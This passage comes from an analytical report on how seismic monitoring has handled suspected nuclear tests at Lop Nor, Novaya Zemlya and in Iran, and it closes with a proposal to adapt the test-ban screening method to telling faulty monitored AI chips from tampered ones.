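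Even then, a collapse after 12 seconds would be hard to reconcile with strong decoupling. Decoupling works best when the explosion leaves the cavity wall intact, and a wall that fails so soon was probably badly damaged. A partly muffled explosion might cause that damage, but then decoupling factors of 20 to 40 would be too high.

### Searches in other data

Kitov applied waveform matching to the treaty network's recordings for 21 to 23 June 2020, using 76 earlier events as templates. He searched three days because he knew the date of the alleged test only from the news and was unsure of the time zone. His program found 30 events in an area of roughly 750 by 750 kilometres, 12 of them on 22 June. The bulletin for the same area and days lists one event, the earthquake near Ürümqi, which Kitov considered too strong to be the alleged test.

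Kitov did not single out any of the 12 as a candidate, and no analyst had reviewed them. The search does show how many small events there may be for each one in the bulletin. Twenty of the 30 fell between 06:00 and 15:00, which he took as a hint of open-pit mining and other industry. This is only partly convincing. Those hours run from about noon to 9 p.m. solar time at Lop Nor, and the six hours before them, when mines also work, had only one event. The alleged test, at about 3:15 p.m. solar time, would not have stood out by its timing.

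Satellite images have not helped much either. Rodgers and Bermudez, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, compared commercial images from 26 March and 25 June 2020 of the northern tunnel area, where China reportedly carried out underground tests of less than 10 kilotonnes. They saw no significant change. A test might have taken place elsewhere on the large site, or in this area without leaving a mark visible in the images. The images are weak evidence against a test that required a lot of new digging there in those three months, but China could have dug the cavity earlier.

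The two researchers also searched several earthquake databases and found no event at the site on that day. This means little for an event of magnitude 2.75, because the public catalogues for the region miss most events of that size.

### The earthquake of February 2022

A larger event near Lop Nor caused no comparable dispute. Stations across central Asia recorded it on 27 February 2022, with an mb of 4.8. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022) found in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* that its waveforms resembled those of earlier earthquakes in the region more than those of China's nuclear tests.

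| | 22 June 2020 | 27 February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 2.75 | 4.8 |
| Strength of the waves | 1 | about 110 |
| Yield if it had been an unmuffled explosion | about 10 tonnes | about 5,000 tonnes |
| Recordings | one good station | stations across central Asia |
| Cause | not established | earthquake |

The 2022 event was nearly as large as the smallest of the 1990s tests, so seismologists could compare them directly. They could also compare it with earthquakes of known cause from the same area. The site's history would have made it easy to suspect a test, but the recordings were good enough to settle the question. The location was just as suspicious in 2020, but without equally good recordings, it influenced the argument more than it should have. Inspectors also cannot visit, because the treaty's procedures for inspections are unavailable until it enters into force.

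### New reference data from Nevada

Few recordings of muffled explosions exist to compare with a suspicious event, and the United States is trying to get more. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) set off a chemical explosion in a tunnel at its Nevada test site. NNSA (2026) said the experiment was aimed especially at detecting decoupled explosions, and gave the alleged Chinese test as an example.

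The explosion belongs to a series that Myers, Abbott and colleagues (2024), in *A multi-Physics Experiment for Low-Yield Nuclear Explosion Monitoring*, describe. The plan is to fire the same 13.6-tonne charge three times and change only the space around it:

| Planned year | Surroundings of the charge | Decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | packed in sand | none |
| 2026 | half-spherical chamber, radius 11 metres | full |
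| 2027 | half-spherical chamber, radius 3.8 metres | partial |

NNSA did not say which shot it fired in September, but the date and stated aim fit the second. The first shot, in October 2023, was equivalent to 16.3 tons of TNT, according to the Seismological Society of America's *New Nevada Experiments Will Improve Monitoring of Nuclear Explosions*. Myers and colleagues report that stations at least 300 kilometres away recorded it.

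Because the charge is the same each time, differences between the recordings should come mainly from the chamber. The team wants to know whether its computer models predict those differences and whether combining several kinds of data can reveal how a charge was placed. It uses seismometers and sensors for sound and electromagnetic pulses, and it packs tracer gases with the explosive to see how quickly they leak through the rock.

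The results will not transfer directly to Lop Nor. The Nevada tunnel runs through layers of compacted volcanic ash, whereas China tested in granite and other rock. If the large chamber muffles the charge by a factor of 20 to 40, the signal will look like that of an unmuffled charge of less than a tonne, and few stations hundreds of kilometres away are likely to record it. Seismologists will have to model how a larger muffled explosion would look from that distance. The partly muffled shot may be the more useful comparison, since a tester who couldn't dig a full-sized chamber unnoticed might settle for a smaller one.

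## How suspicions became accusations, and what the treaty provides instead

The recordings of the Lop Nor event are too weak to show whether the US accusation was right. In three other cases seismologists had better data, and it did not support the suspicion. In the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of exceeding a limit on the size of tests, largely because it estimated their size with a formula that fitted the rock under Nevada. In 1997 it protested to Russia about a small event under the Arctic Ocean that was almost certainly an earthquake. In 2024 people on social media took less than half an hour to call an Iranian earthquake a nuclear test.

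### The Soviet yield dispute

The argument over the Soviet explosions was about their size, since nobody doubted that they were nuclear tests. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974, limited underground tests to 150 kilotonnes. The US Senate did not approve it until 1990, but both governments said that they had observed the limit since 1976. American analysts had to estimate Soviet yields from outside the Soviet Union, relying mainly on P waves.

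Their formula came from American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. For large explosions in Nevada, Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give it as

log₁₀ *Y* = 1.25 mb − 4.95,

where *Y* is the yield in kilotonnes. In the years after 1976, the magnitude of the largest Soviet tests rose to 6.2. The formula turns that into about 630 kilotonnes, more than four times the limit.

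But the rock deep beneath the Nevada site is unusually hot and may even be partly molten, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988). It absorbs much of the energy of P waves. The main Soviet site, Semipalatinsk, lies on old, cold rock that transmits them well, so the same explosion has a larger mb there than in Nevada. To correct for the difference, an analyst subtracts a bias *b* from the magnitude before applying the formula:

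log₁₀ *Y* = 1.25(mb − *b*) − 4.95.

The result depends heavily on *b*, because each 0.1 lowers the yield by a quarter:

| Bias correction | Where the value comes from | Yield for an mb of 6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nevada formula unchanged | 630 kilotonnes |
| 0.2 | US government, from 1977 | 355 kilotonnes |
| 0.35 | Evernden and Marsh's best fit for the Arctic test site | 230 kilotonnes |
| 0.45 | Evernden and Marsh's best fit for Semipalatinsk | 173 kilotonnes |

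An American test had already shown the problem. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kilotonne device called Longshot in Alaska, where the rock also transmits P waves well. The Nevada formula put the yield at 300 kilotonnes, according to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993).

Surface waves mostly bypass the hot rock, so they offered a check on the yields of the Soviet tests. Evernden and Marsh found that, for 33 Soviet explosions, P waves gave yields three to four times as high as surface waves did. This comparison alone could mislead, because explosions at Semipalatinsk often released strain that would make the surface-wave yields too low.

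Another method avoids that problem by using the arrival times of P waves. Hot rock slows P waves as well as weakening them, so their arrival times show how much absorption to expect. Arrival times at a Soviet station at Semipalatinsk gave a bias of 0.45, the same as the surface waves had given.

Even with this correction, the largest Soviet tests averaged about 175 kilotonnes. Evernden and Marsh thought that some might have been slightly over the 150-kilotonne limit, but that a slightly larger bias or a small error in the formula could also explain the excess. A correction of 0.5 would bring the estimated yield of a magnitude 6.2 test down to 150 kilotonnes.

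### Why the correction took more than ten years

Jack Evernden and John Filson demonstrated the bias in the early 1970s, in work that the Defense Department cleared for publication. When the limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force Technical Applications Center (AFTAC), which runs the US monitoring network, was still reporting Soviet yields far above it. The Carter administration protested privately to Moscow. In 1977 AFTAC's scientific reviewers agreed that the estimates needed correcting, but the government adopted a correction of only 0.2.

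According to van der Vink and Paine, the reviewers deliberately chose a low value for the correction so that they would not underestimate a Soviet test. This made missed violations less likely but false alarms more likely. With a correction of 0.2 instead of 0.45, a legal test of 150 kilotonnes would appear to be just over 300. Such estimates might have been acceptable for picking out tests for closer study, but between 1981 and 1990 the government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations based on them.

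Richards and Kim (1997) wrote in *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty* that changing the official procedure took "more than ten years of wrangling". Part of the delay was institutional. Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, sat on an AFTAC panel that reviewed the methods in the late 1970s. Sykes (1997) wrote in *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating* that AFTAC never called the panel together again after most members concluded that the formula gave yields that were too large. The Office of Technology Assessment found that the government did increase the correction several times over the following decade.

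The best remedy was to calibrate the Soviet site with explosions of known yield. Under the 1974 treaty, the two countries were to exchange the yields of two tests from each distinct testing area, but only after they had ratified it. Those data would have improved estimates of Soviet yields, but American senators held back from ratifying partly because they doubted that anyone could measure those yields well enough. The exchange took place in June 1988.

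Officials also misrepresented the uncertainty. They said seismic estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, which means 95% of the estimates for a 150-kilotonne test should fall between 75 and 300 kilotonnes. Robert Barker, who led the US side in the talks on testing limits, told Congress that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotonnes might have been 300. But a 300-kilotonne test had only about one chance in 40 of being estimated at 150 or less.

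A government planning to cheat could not choose the direction of a random error. By the same calculation, a 200-kilotonne test had about one chance in five of appearing legal. Five such tests had about one chance in 2,600 of all appearing legal, if their errors were independent. The bias, by contrast, shifted every estimate for the site in the same direction.

Van der Vink and Paine argue that the delay was partly intentional, because the agencies that judged whether limits were verifiable also opposed further limits on testing. Both men had a stake in the argument. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had placed seismic stations around the Soviet site. But they also quote Frank Gaffney, an opponent of a ban who had just left a senior Pentagon post. He wrote in 1988 that some officials welcomed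 long discussions of irrelevant monitoring techniques as a way to stave off a complete ban.

The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found in 1988 that the Soviet tests were consistent with the 150-kilotonne limit. About 10 of more than 200 had best estimates above the limit, but so did a similar number of American tests when analysts used the same methods. If a country tests right at a limit, random errors will put about half of the estimates above it. The office could not prove that every Soviet test was legal, but it found no pattern of violations.

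Later that year each country let the other measure one of its explosions at close range. The Reagan administration's preferred method, a cable in a hole beside the bomb, gave 155 to 163 kilotonnes for the American test. US officials insisted that the true yield was below the limit, and the Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant seismic stations had measured 140. The Bush administration dropped the word "likely" from its report to Congress in February 1990, and the Senate approved the treaty that September.

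### The Kara Sea event of 16 August 1997

Seven years later, a small seismic event beneath the Kara Sea, with a magnitude of about 3.5, led to another accusation. It was more than 100 kilometres south-east of Russia's test site on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. The treaty banning all tests was less than a year old, and President Clinton was about to send it to the Senate. The data centre was still a prototype in Arlington, Virginia.

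The Washington Post reconstructed what followed in Smith (1997), in *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation*. Together with Sykes's account, it gives this timeline:

| Date in 1997 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 August | Within about an hour, the prototype data centre's software places the event at sea. |
| 18 August | The CIA alerts senior officials that Russia has probably carried out a nuclear test. The data centre's analysts confirm the location at sea. |
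| 20 August | The National Security Council calls the agencies together and orders an effort to get an explanation. The State Department summons Russia's ambassador, and a US diplomat protests in Moscow. |
| 21 August | The Norwegian institute NORSAR tells the Pentagon that the event was offshore, at least 100 kilometres from the test site. |
| 27–28 August | The government releases a statement about an event with "explosive characteristics", and The Washington Times publishes leaked details. |
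| Early September | AFTAC and the committee behind the CIA alert both conclude that the event was at sea. |
| 11 September | British government scientists tell the Pentagon that it resembles an earthquake from 1986. |
| 17 October | Robert Bell of the National Security Council still calls it "more likely than not explosive". |
| 4 November | The CIA withdraws the claim of a nuclear test. |

RFE/RL (1997) reported that Russia denied the accusation and demanded an apology. A spokesman for Russia's atomic energy ministry told the environmental group Bellona (1997) that the event was natural activity under the Kara Sea, but he put its magnitude at only 1 to 2.

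### How the alert went wrong

The CIA had reasons to be suspicious before any seismometer recorded the event. Russia's atomic energy minister had recently visited Novaya Zemlya, and satellite photographs showed equipment going into the ground and cables running from the holes to nearby buildings. One analyst called the activity on 14 and 16 August "a dead ringer" for earlier nuclear tests. AFTAC sent an aircraft to sample the air downwind on 14 August but found no trace of a nuclear explosion.

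Russia said it was conducting weapons experiments without nuclear fission. In such a *subcritical* experiment, chemical explosives blow apart nuclear material without starting a chain reaction. The treaty allows these experiments, but preparing for one can look much like preparing for a nuclear test.

The coincidence was less remarkable than it seemed. Sykes lists five small earthquakes on or near Novaya Zemlya between 1986 and 1997, so the chance of one in any given week was about 1 in 115. If satellites photographed suspicious activity there in ten weeks of each year, an earthquake would coincide with it about once every 11 years. Something similar had apparently happened in January 1996, when activity at the site led officials to suspect that a magnitude 2.4 earthquake more than 200 kilometres away was a nuclear test. In September 1997 an earthquake of about magnitude 4 struck the American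 test site in Nevada while the United States was preparing a subcritical experiment.

The station that could have helped most, an array of sensors in northern Norway called ARCESS, was under repair after a power surge. It was the nearest treaty station and had recorded both Soviet nuclear tests and small earthquakes from the area. KEV, a Finnish station close by, had also recorded the earlier tests, but it was not part of the treaty network. NORSAR had to collect data from such stations separately because there was no system for retrieving it quickly.

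AFTAC passed the seismic data to the CIA on 18 August, and a committee of about ten specialists from several agencies met at once. They set aside the signals from a Russian and a Swedish station because they thought the sensors were not properly calibrated. They concluded from the remaining data that the event was probably at sea but could have been at the test site.

The committee's alert to policymakers left out that uncertainty and placed the event at the test site. Someone had entered the coordinates of an old nuclear test instead of the probable location at sea, a mistake that intelligence officials told Smith they could not explain. One recipient remembered "very high confidence" that the event was an explosion at Novaya Zemlya.

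Sources disagree about how clear the first data were. According to Smith, the data centre's software ruled out the test site within an hour. But NORSAR's *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997* (1997) reports that the first analysis could not rule out a location on land and found signals like those from an explosion. NORSAR's analysts soon had enough data to exclude the test site, a week before the leak.

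The leaked details also exaggerated the event's size, giving a possible yield of 100 to 1,000 tonnes. Many Scandinavian stations lie on old, cold rock and record unusually strong P waves, much as they did from tests at Semipalatinsk. When only these stations detect a small event, its average magnitude comes out too high. Sykes corrected for this and got a magnitude of 3.25, which would mean a yield of about 50 tonnes if the event had been an underground nuclear explosion.

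The Washington Times also reported that the event's depth of zero did not fit an underwater earthquake, but the zero only meant that the depth was unknown.

### An earthquake, or only "not nuclear"

The strongest evidence against a test at Novaya Zemlya came from arrival times. At KEV, the S waves followed the P waves by about eight seconds more than they had after a nuclear test at the site in 1990. If P waves travel at 8 kilometres per second and S waves at 4.5, the S waves fall behind by

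1/4.5 − 1/8 ≈ 0.097 seconds per kilometre.

Eight extra seconds therefore mean about 82 extra kilometres. Richards and Kim put the event 1,127 kilometres from the station and the test 1,048, a difference of 79. Data from one station cannot determine a location, but this difference was enough to rule out the test site. In *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event* (1997), Los Alamos researchers added data from a second station, KBS on Spitsbergen, and placed the event under the Kara Sea.

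The P/S ratio was less decisive. Richards and Kim found a lower ratio at KEV than for several nuclear tests, as one would expect from an earthquake, but had no earthquake recordings from that station for comparison. The Los Alamos group found that above 4 hertz the ratio was within the range for earthquakes in the region and well outside the range for explosions. NORSAR called the ratio inconclusive. Comparing the event with nuclear tests is difficult partly because the 1990 test was about 100 times as strong.

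NORSAR also searched recordings from Spitsbergen by eye and found a second event, of magnitude 2.6, which had occurred at the same place a little more than four hours after the first. At Amderma, a station south of Novaya Zemlya, the waves of the two events were very similar apart from their size. Earthquakes often have aftershocks, but Richards and Kim argued that the aftershocks of a small nuclear test there would be too weak to detect. NORSAR would have preferred several aftershocks but found no others in the next two weeks. It also found no surface waves, so it could not use mb:Ms.

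Marshall, Stewart and Lilwall (1989), in *The seismic disturbance on 1986 August 1 near Novaya Zemlya*, used P waves at distant stations to show that a nearby event in 1986 was an earthquake 24 kilometres deep. Attempts to identify it from nearby stations alone had failed. The 1997 event was about ten times weaker, and distant stations did not record it.

The event had happened several tens of kilometres offshore, in water about 400 metres deep. Richards and Kim argued in *Nature* on 23 October that a nuclear test there was not credible without other evidence, such as underwater sound, radioactivity or a large drilling operation. The CIA had searched for such evidence and found none. Richards and Kim concluded that the event "must therefore have been an earthquake".

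A panel of four experts appointed by the CIA's director was more cautious. According to the agency's statement of 4 November, reproduced with a later report by Smith, the event was almost certainly unconnected with the activity at the test site and was not nuclear. But the panel also found that the seismic data alone could not show with certainty whether the event was an earthquake or an explosion.

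Arms Control Today's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* points out that many respected seismologists disagreed with this caution. One of them, panel member Eugene Herrin of Southern Methodist University, had told Smith in October that the event was not ambiguous, saying, "It's an earthquake."

Richards and Kim asked what best explained all the evidence, including the depth of the water and the absence of a drilling ship, while the panel's reservation was about what the seismic recordings could prove by themselves. NORSAR held a view close to the panel's, that the offshore location suggested an earthquake but the data did not allow a firm conclusion. The reservation was therefore scientifically defensible, but it was irrelevant to the accusation because the treaty bans nuclear explosions and everyone now agreed that this had not been one.

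By that standard, the government could have withdrawn its claim in early September, when its own analysts had placed the event at sea and found no link to the test site. But the CIA was reluctant to rule out an explosion because it had few recordings of earthquakes from the area. An intelligence official told Smith that the agency liked its judgments to rest on "positive evidence", a standard the original alert had not met.

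### The Iranian earthquake of 5 October 2024

By 2024 a suspicion no longer needed a government to spread it. On the evening of 5 October, while many people expected an Israeli attack on Iran, a magnitude 4.5 earthquake struck northern Iran. Fernando, Maguire and colleagues (2025), in *The propagation of seismic waves, misinformation, and disinformation*, traced what people posted about it, mainly on X:

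| Time (UTC) | Minutes after the earthquake | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19:15 | 0 | The earthquake |
| 19:26 | 11 | First post found, an accurate report of an earthquake |
| 19:32 | 17 | First claim that it was not an earthquake but an Israeli strike |
| 19:36 | 21 | Automatic alert of an earthquake in Israel, which never happened |
| 19:38 | 23 | First claim that it was a nuclear test |

The false alert came from EMSC, the European earthquake centre, which looks for sudden rises in online activity about earthquakes. Fernando and colleagues think that Israelis searching for news of the Iranian event triggered it. Some people then took the two "earthquakes" as signs of an exchange of attacks. More than 140,000 people viewed the alert, but fewer than 20,000 viewed the correction that followed 15 minutes later.

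Within a day, people were sharing a seismogram from a station in Armenia as proof of a nuclear test. It showed a different, small event close to the station about seven hours earlier. Some posts cited a "lack of compressional wave" as a sign of an explosion, but explosions produce strong compressional (P) waves. News outlets in India, Britain, the United States and elsewhere repeated the speculation. Persian-language media more often interviewed seismologists and generally described the event accurately.

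Fernando and colleagues analysed surface waves from 22 stations and found that the waves fitted a fault on which one block of rock had been pushed up over another. Such faults are common in the region because its rocks are under compression. An earthquake in the same area in 2015 had a very similar source.

The moment tensor is weaker evidence against an explosion than it appears. The standard version of the method assumes that the source does not change in volume, so it could not have returned a pure explosion. The three numbers for outward or inward movement add up to almost zero, as that assumption requires (1.14 − 1.92 + 0.79 = 0.01). The large sideways component and the close match with the 2015 earthquake are better reasons to reject an explosion.

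The event's median P/S ratio was 1.17, which is high for an earthquake. Other events in the area also had high and variable ratios, so the local rock probably explains the high median. An analyst without local earthquakes for comparison could have misread it.

Earthquake agencies had published a default depth of 10 kilometres, which caused confusion, as it had in 1997. Some people argued that this was too shallow for an earthquake, and others saw it as evidence of a sophisticated weapons programme. Fernando and colleagues suggest that agencies write "unconstrained (fixed at 10 km)" instead.

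The treaty organisation responded four days after the earthquake. CTBTO (2024) reported that more than 25 of its stations had recorded the event and that it was consistent with earlier earthquakes in the area. Fewer than 5,000 people viewed its post on X, while the most viewed false post reached more than 30,000. Fernando and colleagues would like experts to respond within hours, but they recognise that if the organisation regularly commented on suspicious events, people might draw conclusions from its silence about others.

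### Who judges

The statement on Iran was unusual because the data centre does not decide what caused an event. According to Sykes, the United States and several other countries insisted during the treaty negotiations on leaving that judgment to governments. Even when the CTBTO called the Iranian events earthquakes in 2024, its head said only that they were "consistent with previous earthquakes", and the organisation left states to do their own analyses.

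This arrangement keeps an international body from having to accuse one of its members, but it also lets governments that may have a stake in the answer judge first. In the yield dispute, the accuser controlled the formula, the review panel and much of the data.

In 1997 Norway and Britain could check the American suspicion because they had the same network data and their own experts. They did not suspect an explosion and told the Pentagon why. Many states have no such experts and must rely on another government or on independent seismologists. Independent seismologists could work on the Kara Sea event because data from stations such as KEV were open to them.

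The data centre's prototype could have helped to correct the record. Its director, Robert North, was due to present its analysis at a scientific meeting on 25 September 1997, including the conclusion that the event was most likely an earthquake. But Pentagon officials withdrew permission at the last minute. One of them told Smith that the problem was timing, not censorship.

### Consultation and on-site inspection

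Under Article IV of the treaty, a government that suspects a violation should, where possible, first try to resolve the matter with the other state, directly or through the treaty organisation. A state that receives a request for clarification must answer within 48 hours. The government that sent the request can ask for an inspection without waiting for the answer.

A request for an inspection can rest on data from the monitoring network, on a government's own intelligence or on both. It goes to the Executive Council, which will have 51 member states and must decide within 96 hours. At least 30 members have to vote in favour, so 22 can block an inspection by voting against it, abstaining or staying away. A government that relies on secret evidence may have to reveal some of it to win enough votes. If the Council finds a request frivolous or abusive, it can make the accuser pay for the preparations.

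Inspectors would have to reach the country within six days of the request. They could search a single area of up to 1,000 square kilometres and no more than 50 kilometres across, which is too small to cover both of the locations that the CTBTO gave for the Lop Nor signals of 2020. Within it, they could look for

- disturbed ground, fresh tunnelling or drilling, and equipment, from the air and on foot;
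- radioactive particles and gases, by measuring radiation and taking samples of air, soil and water;
- small aftershocks, with portable seismometers;
- a buried cavity, rubble or metal, with radar and measurements of gravity, magnetism and electrical conductivity;
- radioactive material from the explosion itself, by drilling, if a majority of the Council agrees.

The inspection could last 60 days and be extended by up to 70 more. Inspectors would report what they found, and the Council would then consider whether a state had broken the treaty.

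Inspectors need to arrive quickly because some of the evidence soon disappears, including xenon-133, which has a five-day half-life. If the treaty had been in force in 1997 and the United States had requested an inspection on the day of the CIA alert, inspectors could have arrived eight days after the event, when about a third of any xenon-133 would have remained. But they would have followed the alert's coordinates to the test site and found cables and equipment but no nuclear explosion. AFTAC had the right location by 4 September. If the United States had made the request that day, inspectors could have arrived 25 days after the event, when only about 3% of any xenon-133 would have remained.

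The Executive Council will not exist, and none of these procedures will be available, until the treaty enters into force. Until then, governments can question each other through ordinary diplomacy, as the United States did in 1997, but none has to answer or admit inspectors. A White House official told Smith that this is why the Kara Sea affair "makes the case" for the treaty.

Governments could agree to some openness in the meantime. Sykes proposed that the United States, Russia and China set off announced chemical explosions of 20 to 50 tons at their test sites while observers from the other countries watched. The explosions would calibrate stations that opened after the last nuclear tests. The joint measurements of 1988, which helped end the yield dispute, are a precedent. But when arms control groups suggested that international observers attend the American subcritical experiments in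 Nevada in 1997, a senior Pentagon official rejected the idea as unnecessary, too costly for its benefits and imprudent.

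## Applying the method to anomalies in monitored AI chips

Researchers who write about verifying AI agreements often borrow from nuclear arms control, mostly from how inspectors check nuclear materials and seldom from the test-ban network. None appears to have published a procedure for telling a faulty chip from a tampered one. Inspectors could adapt the Vienna data centre's screening rule for this, but on rough assumptions they would still have between 900 and 3,000 unresolved cases a year in a fleet of 100,000 chips.

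### Published comparisons with nuclear verification

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) compares treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, treaties limiting American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and the test bans. Baker describes the test-ban network briefly and cites its detection of all six North Korean tests as evidence that it works. Baker judges each system by the violations it missed and says little about false alarms.

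Baker's main model for chip monitoring is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors would pick chips at random from a declared list, and the operator would let them check those chips for tampering. When the IAEA finds an anomaly, it first asks the state to explain, and it can repeat measurements or request wider access. In theory, Baker writes, a state is "guilty until verified innocent", which resembles the presumption in Vienna that an event is an explosion. In practice, the agency does not report every anomaly to the United Nations.

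Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 IAEA tools. The agency compares a state's declarations with inspectors' findings and outside information, and this cross-checking would suit chips too.

Daley (2026) discusses the test ban at greater length in *Proving the Negative*. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. For AI, Daley recommends joint technical testing before governments settle their positions, like the testing the Group of Scientific Experts did during two decades of work on test-ban verification. The article does not propose a way to classify individual anomalies.

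*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) groups the policies in eight proposals for AI agreements into categories such as on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and re-running declared workloads. None of the categories covers distinguishing faults from tampering.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya writes that a failed check "does not come with a label" showing whether a cheat, a cosmic ray or a software error caused it. The check deters less if a cheat can pass off tampering as a malfunction, but the agreement soon collapses if inspectors treat every malfunction as a breach. Cankaya calls for tests to find the typical false positives and for an agreed procedure for escalating an investigation, but doesn't specify what the investigation should involve and asks readers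 what past arms control could contribute.

One published method resembles seismic statistics, although it checks what a chip is computing, not whether the chip is faulty. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a monitor that measures the electric current feeding a GPU (graphics processing unit, the most common type of AI chip) and compares it with a reference set of recordings of permitted work. The monitor needs no examples of hidden training because it flags anything that does not fit the reference set. It raises an alarm only when it flags three of five consecutive stretches of current. With a complete reference set, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, with no false alarms while the chip was generating text and at most four while it was idle.

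At one setting, the monitor wrongly flagged 0.6% of single stretches during text generation. If these errors were independent, three or more would occur in a group of five about twice in a million groups (10 × 0.006³). But a single cause, such as a failing power supply, could disturb several stretches in a row and make the true rate higher. Model error in mb:Ms poses the same problem.

Some authors doubt that nuclear methods transfer to AI at all. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and that AI has no equivalent. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), inspectors at an AI site would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted from prohibited computation. Both objections concern what AI systems do. Opening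 a case or replacing a part can leave physical traces, so seismic methods fit hardware anomalies better than they fit software.

### Published work on tamper-evident hardware

Engineers distinguish several kinds of protection against tampering. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) defines *tamper evidence* as leaving traces for later inspection, for example on a seal. *Tamper detection* uses sensors to detect vibration, light or changes in radio waves, and a detection triggers a response. One design goal is a low false-positive rate, because a false trigger can make a device unusable even though nobody attacked it.

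*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers both kinds of enclosure for AI chips. An enclosure that only shows tampering could be enough where inspectors can reach the chips and do not need to prevent misuse immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates checking for tampering as easy "if we have good tamper-evident chips to begin with". An inspector who finds a damaged seal would still have to work out what damaged it.

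### Adapting the screening rule

The scheme that follows is an extrapolation from seismic screening. It is not a published proposal, and nobody has tested it on chips.

Like the rule in Vienna, it treats a chip anomaly as possible tampering until a measurement contradicts this. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), applies a similar rule to how chips are used. It requires the owner to power off the hardware if verification cannot give enough assurance.

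The four categories carry over as follows:

1. An anomaly below an agreed size, such as a very short silence, is "not considered".
2. If inspectors have no usable independent record of it, it has "insufficient data".
3. If at least one measurement is inconsistent with tampering, it is "screened out".
4. Otherwise it is "not screened out".

If a seismic event is very deep, it cannot be a bomb. To clear a chip with the same confidence, a measurement has to show that nobody could have tampered with it. Many useful measurements only make a fault more likely. If a sensor triggers just as the cooling fails, heat is probably the cause, but someone might still have opened the case at that moment. Inspectors can use this kind of evidence to decide which anomalies to investigate last, but they should not use it to drop an anomaly from the list.

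The measurements must also come from equipment that the operator cannot alter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests putting measuring devices in tamper-evident containers, which inspectors would examine.

| Chip anomaly | Benign causes | Deliberate causes |
|---|---|---|
| A tamper sensor triggers | Ageing, heat, vibration, a power disturbance | Someone opens or probes the enclosure |
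| A chip stops reporting | Failed memory, network or power supply; a software crash; maintenance | Someone removes the chip or disables its reporting |
| A seal is damaged | Rough transport, heat, poor fitting, repair work | Someone opens the case |

### A triggered tamper sensor

A sensor records when it triggered, so inspectors can compare the time with temperature and power logs. Suppose a room's cooling is outside its normal range for 20 hours a year, or 0.23% of the time, and half of all false triggers happen in those hours. A false trigger is then about 220 times as likely to fall in those hours as tampering at a random time would be. But tampering need not happen at a random time, so a trigger in those hours can lower the priority of the case but can't rule out tampering.

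Neighbouring chips help in the same way. If every sensor in a row of racks triggers within a minute, a power disturbance is more plausible than someone opening all the cases at once. Similarly, if most production batches of 1,000 sensors give about three false triggers a year and one gives 30, that batch probably has a defect. Inspectors could examine a few of its sensors to check that the defect is accidental.

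Two measurements could provide direct evidence against tampering. Continuous footage from a sealed camera might show that nobody came near the rack. The chip's enclosure might also pass a physical test. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes enclosures that generate a secret key from measurements of their own structure. Breaking in changes those measurements, so the right key is good evidence that the enclosure is intact. A wrong key would not tell inspectors the cause, because heat or a knock might also have changed the structure. Like the tests in Vienna, this test can help rule out a violation but cannot prove one.

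### A chip that stops reporting

Silence is probably the most common anomaly, because so many ordinary failures cause it. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) quotes figures from the Chinese company Alibaba showing that each month 0.057% of the links between servers and their rack's network switch fail, and 0.051% of the switches have a critical error or crash. At those rates, 100,000 chips with one link each would lose 57 links a month. With 32 chips to a rack, they would fill 3,125 racks and lose a switch about every three weeks.

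A failed switch can cut off reports from all 32 chips in a rack at once. Inspectors should count that as one event with one likely cause, just as the data centre in Vienna groups signals from many stations into one event. If a single chip stops reporting while its neighbours continue, the switch is probably not the cause.

Inspectors can learn less from the length of a silence. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the software chips use to exchange data, cites a study in which slowdowns from network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average, so an hour's silence would be unremarkable in a busy cluster.

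Many chips also return to service without repair. *Leto* (2026) cites two published figures for the share of failures that operators fixed by restarting the job on the same hardware. It was 22.7% in 19 large training jobs at the Chinese company ByteDance and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. The gap is wide enough that one operator's record is a poor guide to what is normal for another.

Faults also tend to recur in the same machines. *AIReSim* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a small proportion of servers cause most of the repeated failures. At Meta, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations to seven servers, and some of those investigations took several days (*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, 2026). A server with a long history of faults is likely to have another, but a server that someone has altered might also fail repeatedly.

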